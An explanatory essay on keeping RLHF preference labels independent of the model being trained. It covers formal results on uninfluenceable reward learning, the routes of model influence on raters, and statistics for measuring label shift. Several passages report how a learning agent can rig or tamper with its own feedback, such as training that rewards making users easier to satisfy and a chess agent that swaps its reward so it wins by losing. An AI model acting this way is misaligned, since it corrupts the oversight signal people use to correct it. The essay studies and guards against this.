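# Collecting human feedback that stays independent of the model being trained

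## How a model can influence the feedback that trains it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant. A language model first learns only to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, so it will reproduce whatever the collection contains, including the harmful parts. Developers then pay people, called raters, to compare two or more of the model's answers, and they adjust the model to give more answers of the kind the raters chose. The records of which answers the raters judged better are called preference data.

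Human feedback can only correct a model if the judgments come from somewhere other than the model. Raters now use chatbots in their own time. Some see a model's proposed label next to the answers they are judging, and some follow guidelines that a model first drafted. In each case, part of the signal that should correct the model comes from that model or a similar one, so training partly rewards the model for agreeing with itself. Collecting independent feedback means finding where this can happen, measuring how much it does, and preventing it where it matters.

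### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, raters rank possible answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Where several raters judged the same item, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority vote. They then train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, including answers that nobody has rated. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With either approach, the language model learns from the comparisons, including any errors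 in them.

The reward model is a statistical estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as inferring a hidden quantity, how much people value each answer, from noisy choices. The usual assumption linking the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If a rater picked A because a label on the screen marked it as recommended, training raises r(A) exactly as much as if the rater had read both answers closely and found A better.

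Developers go through this cycle repeatedly. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract as running for about six weeks, with raters' work arriving in weekly batches, and says data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages. Developers prefer to have raters judge answers from the current family of models, a practice called on-policy collection, because models phrase things differently and a reward model works best on text like the text it was trained on. Researchers also increasingly gather feedback from people already using a released model, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). The people whose choices train one version may therefore have spent months using the version before it.

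A system's actions can change how people give feedback, so that they later approve of behaviour they would not have endorsed at first. *REALab* (2020) makes this point and introduces a simulated environment for studying such problems. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's reported satisfaction. Training may favour behaviour that makes the user easier to satisfy, for instance by getting the user into the habit of giving high ratings. The model does not need to plan this. If some feature of its answers tends to make raters more favourable to it, answers with that feature score higher, and training produces more of them.

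The formula also shows which kinds of influence distort the feedback. If a rater becomes more generous toward every answer, both scores rise by the same amount, and the comparison is unaffected because it depends only on the difference between them. But a rater who has come to like this model's style raises the scores only of answers written in that style. If that preference is worth one point, the rater will choose an answer in the model's style over an equally good answer in another style 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

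### What independence means

A label is independent of a model if the same rater, given the same prompt and answers, would have been equally likely to give that label had the model been different. This definition holds the text of the answers fixed and varies everything else the model could have influenced, including the hints on the screen, the instructions, and the rater's past reading. It compares probabilities because the same rater may label the same answers differently on different occasions.

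A label can be independent of the model and still agree with it. A rater who marks down an answer that gives Sydney as Australia's capital agrees with any competent model, but would have done the same if no model existed. Independent labels can also be wrong, because people make mistakes without a model's influence. No one can observe what a single label would have been without the model, but a collector can estimate the model's effect over many labels, for example by hiding its contribution on a random share of items and comparing the results.

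The definition depends on the rater already having a preference, but people form some preferences while being asked. It also does not specify whether someone's earlier or later preferences should count once a model has changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents this question as central to alignment.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises a version of this idea. The agent in the paper is a program that takes actions and receives observations. It has to learn its reward function while already trying to maximise it. A learning process is a rule that turns the full record of the agent's actions and observations, h, into probabilities over possible reward functions, P(R | h). The problem is that h includes the agent's own actions.

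The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function is a fact about the world that the agent can only discover. Formally, there has to be some rule P(R | w), linking each possible world w to a reward function without reference to anything the agent does, such that for every record h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) · P(w | h), summing over all worlds w.

In an uninfluenceable process, the record can change the reward function only by changing the agent's estimate of which world it is in. *Unriggable* is a weaker condition: the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible worlds is rich enough, every unriggable process also has the same averages as some uninfluenceable one.

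In their running example, a child asks either the mother or the father which career to pursue, and that parent's answer is final. The child's reward function gives 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand.

Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to both say banker or both say doctor. Then the right career is already fixed and asking either parent reveals it, so the process is uninfluenceable.

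Now suppose the parents answer independently, so that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, each career has an even chance, so the child cannot change the odds and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. Consider the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career. This world is still possible after that answer, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father makes medicine the right career in the same world. Both cannot be facts about that world, so the child's choice of whom to ask determines the right career there.

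Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child asks the mother. The process is riggable, and the child no longer learns anything by asking. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 from the reward for asking the mother, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because doing so is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 1, even though asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0).

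Their chess example shows why the difference between the two conditions matters in practice. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Over many games the reward still favours white half the time, so the process counts as unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is far easier than winning. For feedback on language models, an unchanged average is therefore weak evidence of independence. Suggestions that push equal numbers of labels in each direction can change many judgments without changing the overall win rate.

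Their remedy is to make the agent's target the answer that people would have given had the agent not interfered. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write its own. If it is told to maximise what *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched it on, its own note is no evidence of what the target is. Formally, one picks a fixed default policy and, for each possible world, works out which reward functions that policy would have led to. This change makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

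The experiment used a small grid where each step cost 0.1 and the mother stood farther away than the father. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer set the standard for reward. With all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely, the ordinary learner went to the father because he was closer. It earned 5.2 by the reward it had learned, but only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual learner walked to the mother and earned 5.0. When both parents would have said doctor, the ordinary learner asked neither, because without an answer it still gave half weight to the banker's reward.

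The remedy has drawbacks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyses the same construction with causal diagrams, suggests that a default policy with minimal influence may be a good guide to what a non-manipulated user wants. It also warns that the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default. The agent must also be able to estimate how people would have responded under that default. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. RLHF is such a process in practice, because developers revise the instructions and questions between batches. Strict uninfluenceability is therefore out of reach, and the useful question is how close a given collection comes to it. The nearest everyday equivalent of the sealed envelope is a judgment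 that the rater records before seeing any model's output for that item.

Uesato and colleagues proposed a different fix, in which the agent learns only from feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it takes. The agent then gains nothing by taking an action that corrupts the feedback. In their simulated environment, this method avoided tampering, while standard reinforcement learning did not. Their proof assumes that corruption shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. This holds for the generous rater described earlier but not for the rater who prefers the model's style, so raters must still be chosen and briefed carefully.

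### Five routes of influence

The formal work does not specify how a model influences its feedback. In practice, a model can influence a label in five ways, and a safeguard against one usually does little to prevent the others.

The most basic way a model influences its feedback is through the answers raters compare. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. A rater with no AI experience who must choose between two flattering answers will record a preference for one sort of flattery. That label meets the definition above, but the model has still influenced the data set because its output determined the choices. Developers cannot remove this influence completely without giving up the on-policy data that training seems to need.

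Suggestions shown on screen influence raters more directly. A suggestion is any label, score or critique from a model that the rater sees during the task. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A label given after a suggestion is a model-influenced label, even when the rater is sure they ignored the suggestion.

Raters can also paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. The developer then receives what looks like an ordinary human label. The chatbot may well belong to another company. This is one reason it matters which models a label must be independent of.

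Habits and tastes that raters formed earlier are harder to see, because nothing in the task reveals them. Someone who reads assistant-written prose all day may come to judge good writing by its structure and tone. A rater's AI exposure is how much they have used AI systems or read their text beforehand. Hiding suggestions does not remove the effect of this exposure, and the rater's preference may be sincere.

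Finally, a model can influence feedback through the instructions given to raters. Coyne cites many studies showing that small differences in the wording of a question can substantially change the answers. If a developer asks a model to draft the guidelines or a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), that model's standards for quality influence every rater. Raters who share a rubric will probably agree more often. Since agreement between raters is one of the most common measures of data quality, the model's influence can look like an improvement in the data.

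### Independent of which model?

"Had the model been different" can mean three things. The narrowest is independence from the model now in training, which collectors can largely achieve by hiding its suggestions from raters. Independence from its predecessors is harder to achieve, because raters who worked on earlier rounds learned the job on earlier versions' answers, and those versions are in effect the same model a few months earlier. The strictest is independence from all language models. A rater who has never used the developer's product but talks to a competitor's every day is independent in the first sense but not in the third.

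*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that only the narrow test matters. Earlier theory had found that when a single isolated model retrains on its own outputs, human selection among those outputs moves it steadily toward what people want. Zhang and colleagues coupled two models, so that each retrains on a mixture of real data, its own outputs and the other's.

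The main image experiment used a formula in place of human selectors. The formula favoured warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Each round used 8,000 training images, half real and half selected. The experimenters then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected images, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. This improved the warm model by its own standard as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model. At a higher share, the same addition made it worse, because much of its training data reflected the preference for cool colours. When the two models were very strongly coupled, both scored low and more selection changed little.

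In a second experiment, two copies of a small language model, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, each trained only on the other's kind of data. Each copy's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other's inputs rose. A developer who tested each copy only on its own task would have missed this increase.

Zhang and colleagues fairly describe these set-ups as stress tests and existence proofs, since the preferences were deliberately in conflict and the theory assumes much simpler models than real ones. No human raters took part either. Applying the result to raters means assuming that someone who has picked up habits from a competitor's model can influence training as the competitor's data would. I think this is reasonable only as a hypothesis, but developers can easily guard against the risk in part by asking raters about every assistant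 they use, not only the developer's own.

### Which uses need independence

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which helps to settle where the effort should go. On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked this way. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. On the *evidence* model, raters tell the designers something they do not already know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Anthropic's early RLHF work was closer to this, because the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement. On the *authority* model, raters decide the matter because they represent the public,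 as a randomly chosen jury or legislature might.

Extension, in which raters apply the designers' policy, requires the least independence from raters. If a model's suggestion states the policy correctly, a rater who follows it has applied the policy correctly. But the reference labels that designers write to check the raters must be independent of the model. If designers write those labels with a model's help, no independent check remains to detect when the model departs from the policy.

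Coyne invokes Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of moderately reliable judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided they do not share their errors. Raters who consulted the same chatbot may share its errors, so the judgments of a hundred such raters are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

Coyne argues that raters' decisions have authority because the raters are independent, and that designers suppress this independence when they select raters who agree with them, calibrate raters through worked examples, and overrule raters who deviate. His argument is about pressure from designers, but the same pressure can also reach raters through a model the designers trained, where it is less visible.

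The table pairs the examples for which Coyne recommends a role with the independence that each role seems to require.

| Judgment | Role Coyne recommends | Independence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence | Mainly in the designers' own reference labels |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Needed, though a reliable reference can catch errors |
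| Is it offensive to reproduce this lyric? | Evidence about community standards | Needed, from other companies' models as well |
| Should the assistant take a stance on who won a disputed election? | Authority | Needed most, since the raters' standing is the whole basis for the answer |

Some preference data doesn't require independent human judgment. Lambert describes math problems where a program can check which answer is correct, and instructions such as starting every sentence with the letter g, where the better answer is the one that follows the instruction. Independence matters most for the labels that developers hold back for testing. If the same influence has shaped both the training and test labels, a model that has learned to exploit it will score better on the test, and the developer will mistake the exploitation for progress.

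## Measuring how far labels lean toward the model

To measure how much a model's suggestions change labels, a collector needs comparison labels from similar people who saw no suggestions. The collector must arrange for these before the work starts. If every rater sees a suggestion on every item, no later analysis can recover what they would have chosen alone. Asking the same people to judge the items again doesn't help much, because they have already read the suggestions. Hiring new raters afterwards is a little better, but any difference might come from the new people or from a change in the instructions.

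### The control arm

The control arm is a randomly chosen share of items that raters judge without a suggestion. Software should choose these items, because a project manager may hide suggestions mainly on easy items or only in the first week, and the two sets of labels would then differ for reasons other than the suggestions. The model still has to produce a suggestion for every control item, using the same version and prompt as for the rest. The system stores this suggestion without showing it to raters, so the collector can later count how often their own judgments matched it.

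The simplest design mixes control items, which show no suggestion, into every rater's queue, so that each rater's labels with and without suggestions can be compared. However, someone who has read several hundred suggestions learns what the model tends to prefer and may apply it to the control items. This carry-over moves control labels toward the model too, so the measured influence comes out too small. A collector can check for it by randomly assigning a small group of raters to never see suggestions. If they match the hidden suggestions 52% of the time, and the other raters match them 58% of the time on their control items, about six points are probably carry-over.

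In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts used a Latin square design to assign topics to the paragraphs of interview transcripts. Each expert labeled one transcript with GPT-4's suggested topics and another without them, and every transcript was labeled both ways. This rotation keeps a strict expert or a difficult transcript from looking like an effect of the suggestions. However, the suggestions can still influence the later unaided labels of experts who worked with them first.

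For every label, the system should store:

- the suggestion, its source model and version, and whether the rater saw it
- the rater's identity, and how many suggestions that person had already seen
- the rater's first answer, if the interface asks for one before showing the suggestion

The collector will also need a few hundred items with reference answers that experts wrote without a model's help.

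### Calculating the shift

Here is an invented example. A developer collects one label on each of 10,000 comparisons. Raters judge 1,000 of these without a suggestion, and their labels match the hidden suggestion 58% of the time. On the other 9,000 they see the suggestion, and their labels match it 74% of the time. The shift toward the model is the difference:

shift = 74% − 58% = 16 percentage points

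Raters often agree with a competent model because the better answer is obvious, so the 74% means little without the control arm. The shift implies that suggestions moved a net total of about 1,440 of the 9,000 labels to the model's side.

The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 9,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The shift therefore probably lies between 13 and 19 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the control arm, so collecting more labels with suggestions would barely reduce it. With a control arm of this size, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 4.6 points. Even if it had split the 10,000 items equally, the true shift would have to be about 2.8 points for it to have the same chance.

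This calculation treats labels as independent, but they are not independent if the developer assigns each rater to a single arm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If each rater gives 20 labels and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the standard error in the example rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points. Nobody has directly measured ρ for raters in RLHF, so a collector should estimate it from a pilot.

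A small shift can also mean that raters and the model already agreed on nearly everything. Dividing the shift by the share of labels that would have disagreed without the suggestions corrects for this. In the example, that share is 42%, so the suggestions changed 16/42, or about 38%, of those labels. Economists call this figure the persuasion rate, and *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) traces it to research on biased news and voting. The same paper defines a backward rate, which divides the shift by the share of labels that match after raters see the suggestions. Here, the suggestions caused 16/74, or about 22%, of the matches, though nobody can tell which ones.

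The 38% is exact only if suggestions push nobody away from the model's choice. Suppose some raters distrust the model, and seeing its choice moves 5 points of labels from agreement to disagreement. The suggestions must then have moved 21 points toward agreement to produce the net shift of 16, so the true rate is 21/42, or 50%. In general the simple ratio is a lower bound, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains. A net shift of zero can hide large movements in both directions, much as an unchanged average could in Armstrong and colleagues' chess example.

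Collectors should therefore also calculate the shift separately for each type of item and each group of raters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, although over half of the annotators did not answer the attitude survey.

Measuring the lean item by item is riskier. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a control group with an advice group case by case and counted any movement away from the advice as zero. With only a few raters per case, chance alone will move some cases toward the advice and others away, so counting the movements away as zero gives a positive average even when the advice has no effect. Pooling the items before calculating the rate avoids this.

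### Weight of advice

Where raters give a numeric score, and give it once before and once after seeing the suggestion, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (suggestion − first)

A rater who first scores an answer 4, sees the model suggest 8 and settles on 6 has moved halfway to the suggestion, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the suggestion gives 0, and adopting it gives 1. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) distinguishes this measure from how close the final score is to the model's. If the model suggests 8 and two raters both finish at 7, the one who started at 3 has a weight of 0.8 and the one who started at 7 has a weight of 0.

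The formula can give extreme weights when the first answer is close to the suggestion. If a rater starts at 7, sees 8 and ends at 9, the weight is 2. If the first answer equals the suggestion, the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, excluded cases where the first answer and the suggestion were less than five units apart, and cut off weights below 0 or above 1. This makes the average stable but hides everyone who moved away from the suggestion. A collector who does this should report how many cases it affected.

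An average weight of 0.4 may mean that every rater moved 40% of the way toward the model's suggestion, or that 40% of raters copied it and the rest ignored it. Copying is the greater concern because a copied label contains none of the rater's own judgment. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separates how often people change their answer from how far they move when they do.

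People also change their minds on a second look without any advice. To measure how often this happens, some raters should get a second look with no suggestion.

Regressing the final score on the rater's first score and the suggestion avoids dividing by small gaps between the two. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology assessments, ran this regression separately on good and bad advice. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's own, the AI's estimate received a weight of 0.74 and the person's received 0.26. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth, it received 0.30 and the person's received 0.64, so people partly resisted bad advice but were still influenced by it.

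A rater choosing between two answers can only keep their first choice or switch, so the usual measure is the switch fraction, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. Researchers calculate it with different denominators. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses all cases, while *Beyond AI advice* uses only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the invented example, the first method would give 16% and the second 38%, if no rater switched away from the AI's answer.

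### Changing the model that makes the suggestion

A control arm does not show whether raters followed this particular model or whether any suggestion would have made them look harder at the answers. To find out, a collector can take items on which two models disagree and randomly choose whose suggestion to display. Suppose raters choose model A's preferred answer 66% of the time when they see A's suggestion and 38% of the time when they see B's. The 28-point gap is the effect of switching models. This tests the definition of independence directly, because the prompt and answers stay the same and only the model changes. The test needs no reference answers, but it does not measure influence on items where the two models agree.

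A collector can also plant suggestions known to be wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos without AI and then again with AI scores on screen. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points, which gave 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. They kept only errors that an expert could check by watching the video, so this kind of test probably overestimates how well raters catch subtler mistakes. Labels on planted items should not go into the training data.

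### Errors that raters share with the model

If suggestions lead raters into the model's mistakes, raters will become less accurate on the items the model gets wrong. Checking this requires reference answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from tasks including fact-checking, spotting deception and judging unsafe actions. They calculated how often the most common answer among three raters was right when the model was wrong.

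| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | about 36–37% |
| Three candidate answers with reasons | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts, most of them pre-filled | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Raters who saw candidate answers had about the same overall accuracy as unaided raters, but they corrected the model on only about 7% of all items, compared with 12.7% for unaided raters. Their accuracy was similar overall because they did better on items the model got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the assisted labels are worse for training, where labels are supposed to correct the model's errors.

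Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that assistance caused the differences. They also scored raters against the model's separate answers to each question, which could differ from the advice raters saw.

Even unaided raters share some errors with a model, because some questions are hard for everyone. The correlation between their errors and the model's was 0.41, so a collector should compare assisted raters with unaided ones rather than with zero. The errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, so a swap test between two such models will miss the many mistakes they share.

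On questions with three or more options, a collector can also count how often a rater and the model choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this measure to pairs of models. The measure does not work on questions with two options, because if the rater and the model are both wrong, they must have chosen the same answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a more general measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the model's predictions alone, and how much better it could do if it also had the human judgments. If raters only copy the model, the gain is zero. Comparing the gain in the control arm with the gain under suggestions shows how much information the suggestions removed.

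### Why agreement and accuracy miss the problem

Suggestions raise agreement between raters even when they add no accuracy. In the invented example, if every item has the same 58% chance of matching the model's label, two raters working alone would give the same label about 51% of the time. With suggestions on screen and a 74% chance of a match, they would agree about 62% of the time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), unanimous agreement among five raters rose from 8% to 38% when the interface pre-highlighted a model's labels.

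Hiring more raters does not remove the influence either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue this about raters under stress, but their arithmetic applies to anything that pushes labels in one direction. If a share f of labels shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ however many labels there are. In the example, f is 0.9 and δ is 16 percentage points, so a pair that raters would have split evenly moves to about 64% in favour of the model's choice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to that pair scores the model's choice about 0.6 higher than an equally good answer.

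Training can then enlarge this lead. In an idealised version, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by exp(lead / λ), where λ sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its starting point. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, these odds more than triple.

Developers also test the reward model on comparisons held back from training and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how sensitive this test is to bad labels. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of a public data set's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

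When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and at 30% it fell by 4.5. The average gap between the model's scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at 32.6%.

Randomly swapping labels mostly shrinks the gap between two answers' scores, but accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Suppose one answer should score one point higher than the other, so that raters choose it 73% of the time. If a random 10% of labels are swapped, that share falls to 68% and the gap to about 0.78 points. The same answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

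Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Model influence may well concentrate on these close calls, since a rater with no strong preference has little reason to reject the model's suggestion.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching them would have seen steady improvement.

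Wu's experiment swapped labels at random, which pushes them both ways, while a model's suggestions tend to push labels toward its own preferences. The experiment therefore does not measure model influence, and the 16-point shift in the invented example is not comparable with Wu's 16.3%. Production reward models are usually much larger than the two Wu trained and may tolerate more bad labels. However, Wu's test labels stayed clean, which made the experiment easier than real conditions, where suggestions may have shaped the developer's test labels too.

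The same problem affects tests of the language model itself. When Choi and colleagues scored GPT-4's topic labels against those of experts working alone, an average of 44.0% counted as correct. This rose to 71.4% when the experts had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although its labels came from the same procedure in both cases. On one transcript the score rose from 31.4% to 84.9%, and on another only from 68.4% to 71.1%, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction.

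Existing reference labels can also mislead. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), when readers were scored against the data set's original labels, AI assistance appeared to raise their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% on 50 images. On the 27 images that remained clear-cut under an independent radiologist standard, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of images differ. A measure that corrects for unequal class sizes also still showed a gain of 4.6 points.

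Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% of swapped labels, but only with several trained reward models or a reference known to be clean. Labels from the control arm can provide a partial reference. If the reward model does clearly better on labels given with suggestions than on the control labels, it has probably learned some of the suggesting model's preferences.

### What a control arm cannot detect

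The control arm measures only the effect of on-screen suggestions. Influence that reaches both arms equally cancels out when the collector subtracts one from the other. If years of using chatbots have given raters a taste for the model's style, that taste is already part of the 58% in the example. If the same people had never used a chatbot, the figure might have been 50%, and the calculated shift would still be 16 points. Estimating the effect of earlier chatbot use requires a comparison with raters who have little AI exposure, or with judgments from before 2022.

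Labelers in both arms compare the same answers. They also get the same version of any instructions that a model helped write, unless the collector randomly assigns different versions.

Raters who secretly consult a chatbot create a different error. They may do so more often on control items, where they get no on-screen help, which would raise the match rate in the control arm and make the measured shift smaller than the real one. The measured shift could therefore be close to zero even when raters rely heavily on outside chatbots.

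## Choosing raters with little AI exposure

A control arm cannot detect a preference for AI assistants' style that raters had before they were hired, so the collector has to address it during recruitment by asking candidates about their AI exposure and hiring only those below a set limit. The limit costs money and changes who is on the panel, and the evidence for its effects is mostly indirect.

### What counts as exposure

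Screening can start with candidates' own use of AI assistants, where what they use one for matters more than how often they use it. Drafting every email with a chatbot gives a person far more opportunity to adopt its answers as their standard than asking it for a recipe once a month does. Use at work needs its own question, because people may not think of it as using AI. For example, a customer service agent whose software proposes replies reads and approves model text all day. People also read AI text without using an assistant, in articles, search summaries and messages from colleagues.

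Earlier labelling work also counts as AI exposure. A rater who spent six months correcting a model's labels is well practised in that model's judgments, even if they have never used a chatbot at home. The best evidence that exposure has a lasting influence is about this kind of work.

### Influence that outlasts the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to judge whether images of fictional tissue samples had more dark or light cells. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation with each image. It was always right except on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light, where it was always wrong. In one experiment, assisted participants misjudged 35% of these images while they had the AI and 18% after the researchers removed it. Participants who never saw the AI misjudged 6% and 5% in the same two phases. In another experiment, the assisted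 group's error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the researchers removed the AI.

The researchers also showed images that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer, and that the AI had never judged. Participants who had previously worked with the AI put 58% of these images in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% for other participants. In the later experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%. This is the most worrying result for preference data, where many comparisons are close and raters have little else to guide them.

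In the later experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but noticing them did not fully protect people from being misled. Practicing without the AI first didn't protect them either. One group sorted 40 images alone and misjudged 7% of the difficult ones, then misjudged 37% once the AI began advising them. A rater hired for low exposure to AI can therefore lose that advantage within a single session.

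Vicente and Matute tested people within the same session, so their results do not show how long the influence lasts. They suggest that people may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the AI's rule as their own. Only the second explanation would be a good reason to reject someone who did assisted labelling last year. Glickman and Sharot (2024) also found, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves across several kinds of task.

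Warning raters about AI errors helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted less of the AI's bias when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. However, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI, so briefing raters who have AI experience is only a partial substitute for hiring raters who don't.

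Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied professionals over a longer period and in their normal work, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared the examinations that doctors did *without* the tool in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study was observational, that the two groups of patients differed, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The difference in sex cannot explain the fall, though, because the later group contained more men, and doctors found adenomas more often in men.

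A prospective Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after losing it. Across all the doctors, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.95 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish estimate is also uncertain and the two studies counted different growths.

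The Norwegian result makes it hard to claim that routine AI use generally damages unaided judgment. Colonoscopy also depends more on attention than on taste. A doctor who has come to rely on the tool might miss a polyp, and a rater who has come to rely on suggestions might read less closely, but neither study shows whether people come to share an AI's preferences.

### People who do not use AI

Model text can also reach people through other people. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this influence in speech, because people in an unscripted conversation cannot paste in a chatbot's words. They identified words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits human writing, then tracked them in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous talk. They estimated how often people would have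 used each word without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words whose use had changed similarly before its release.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. "Delve" rose by only 9% in a general sample of podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

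Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in the general sample. The decline began as the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, though OpenAI also released a new model for free at about that time. Exposure may therefore lead people to avoid a model's style as well as adopt it. A rater who marks an answer down because it "sounds like ChatGPT" is also giving a label that depends on the model.

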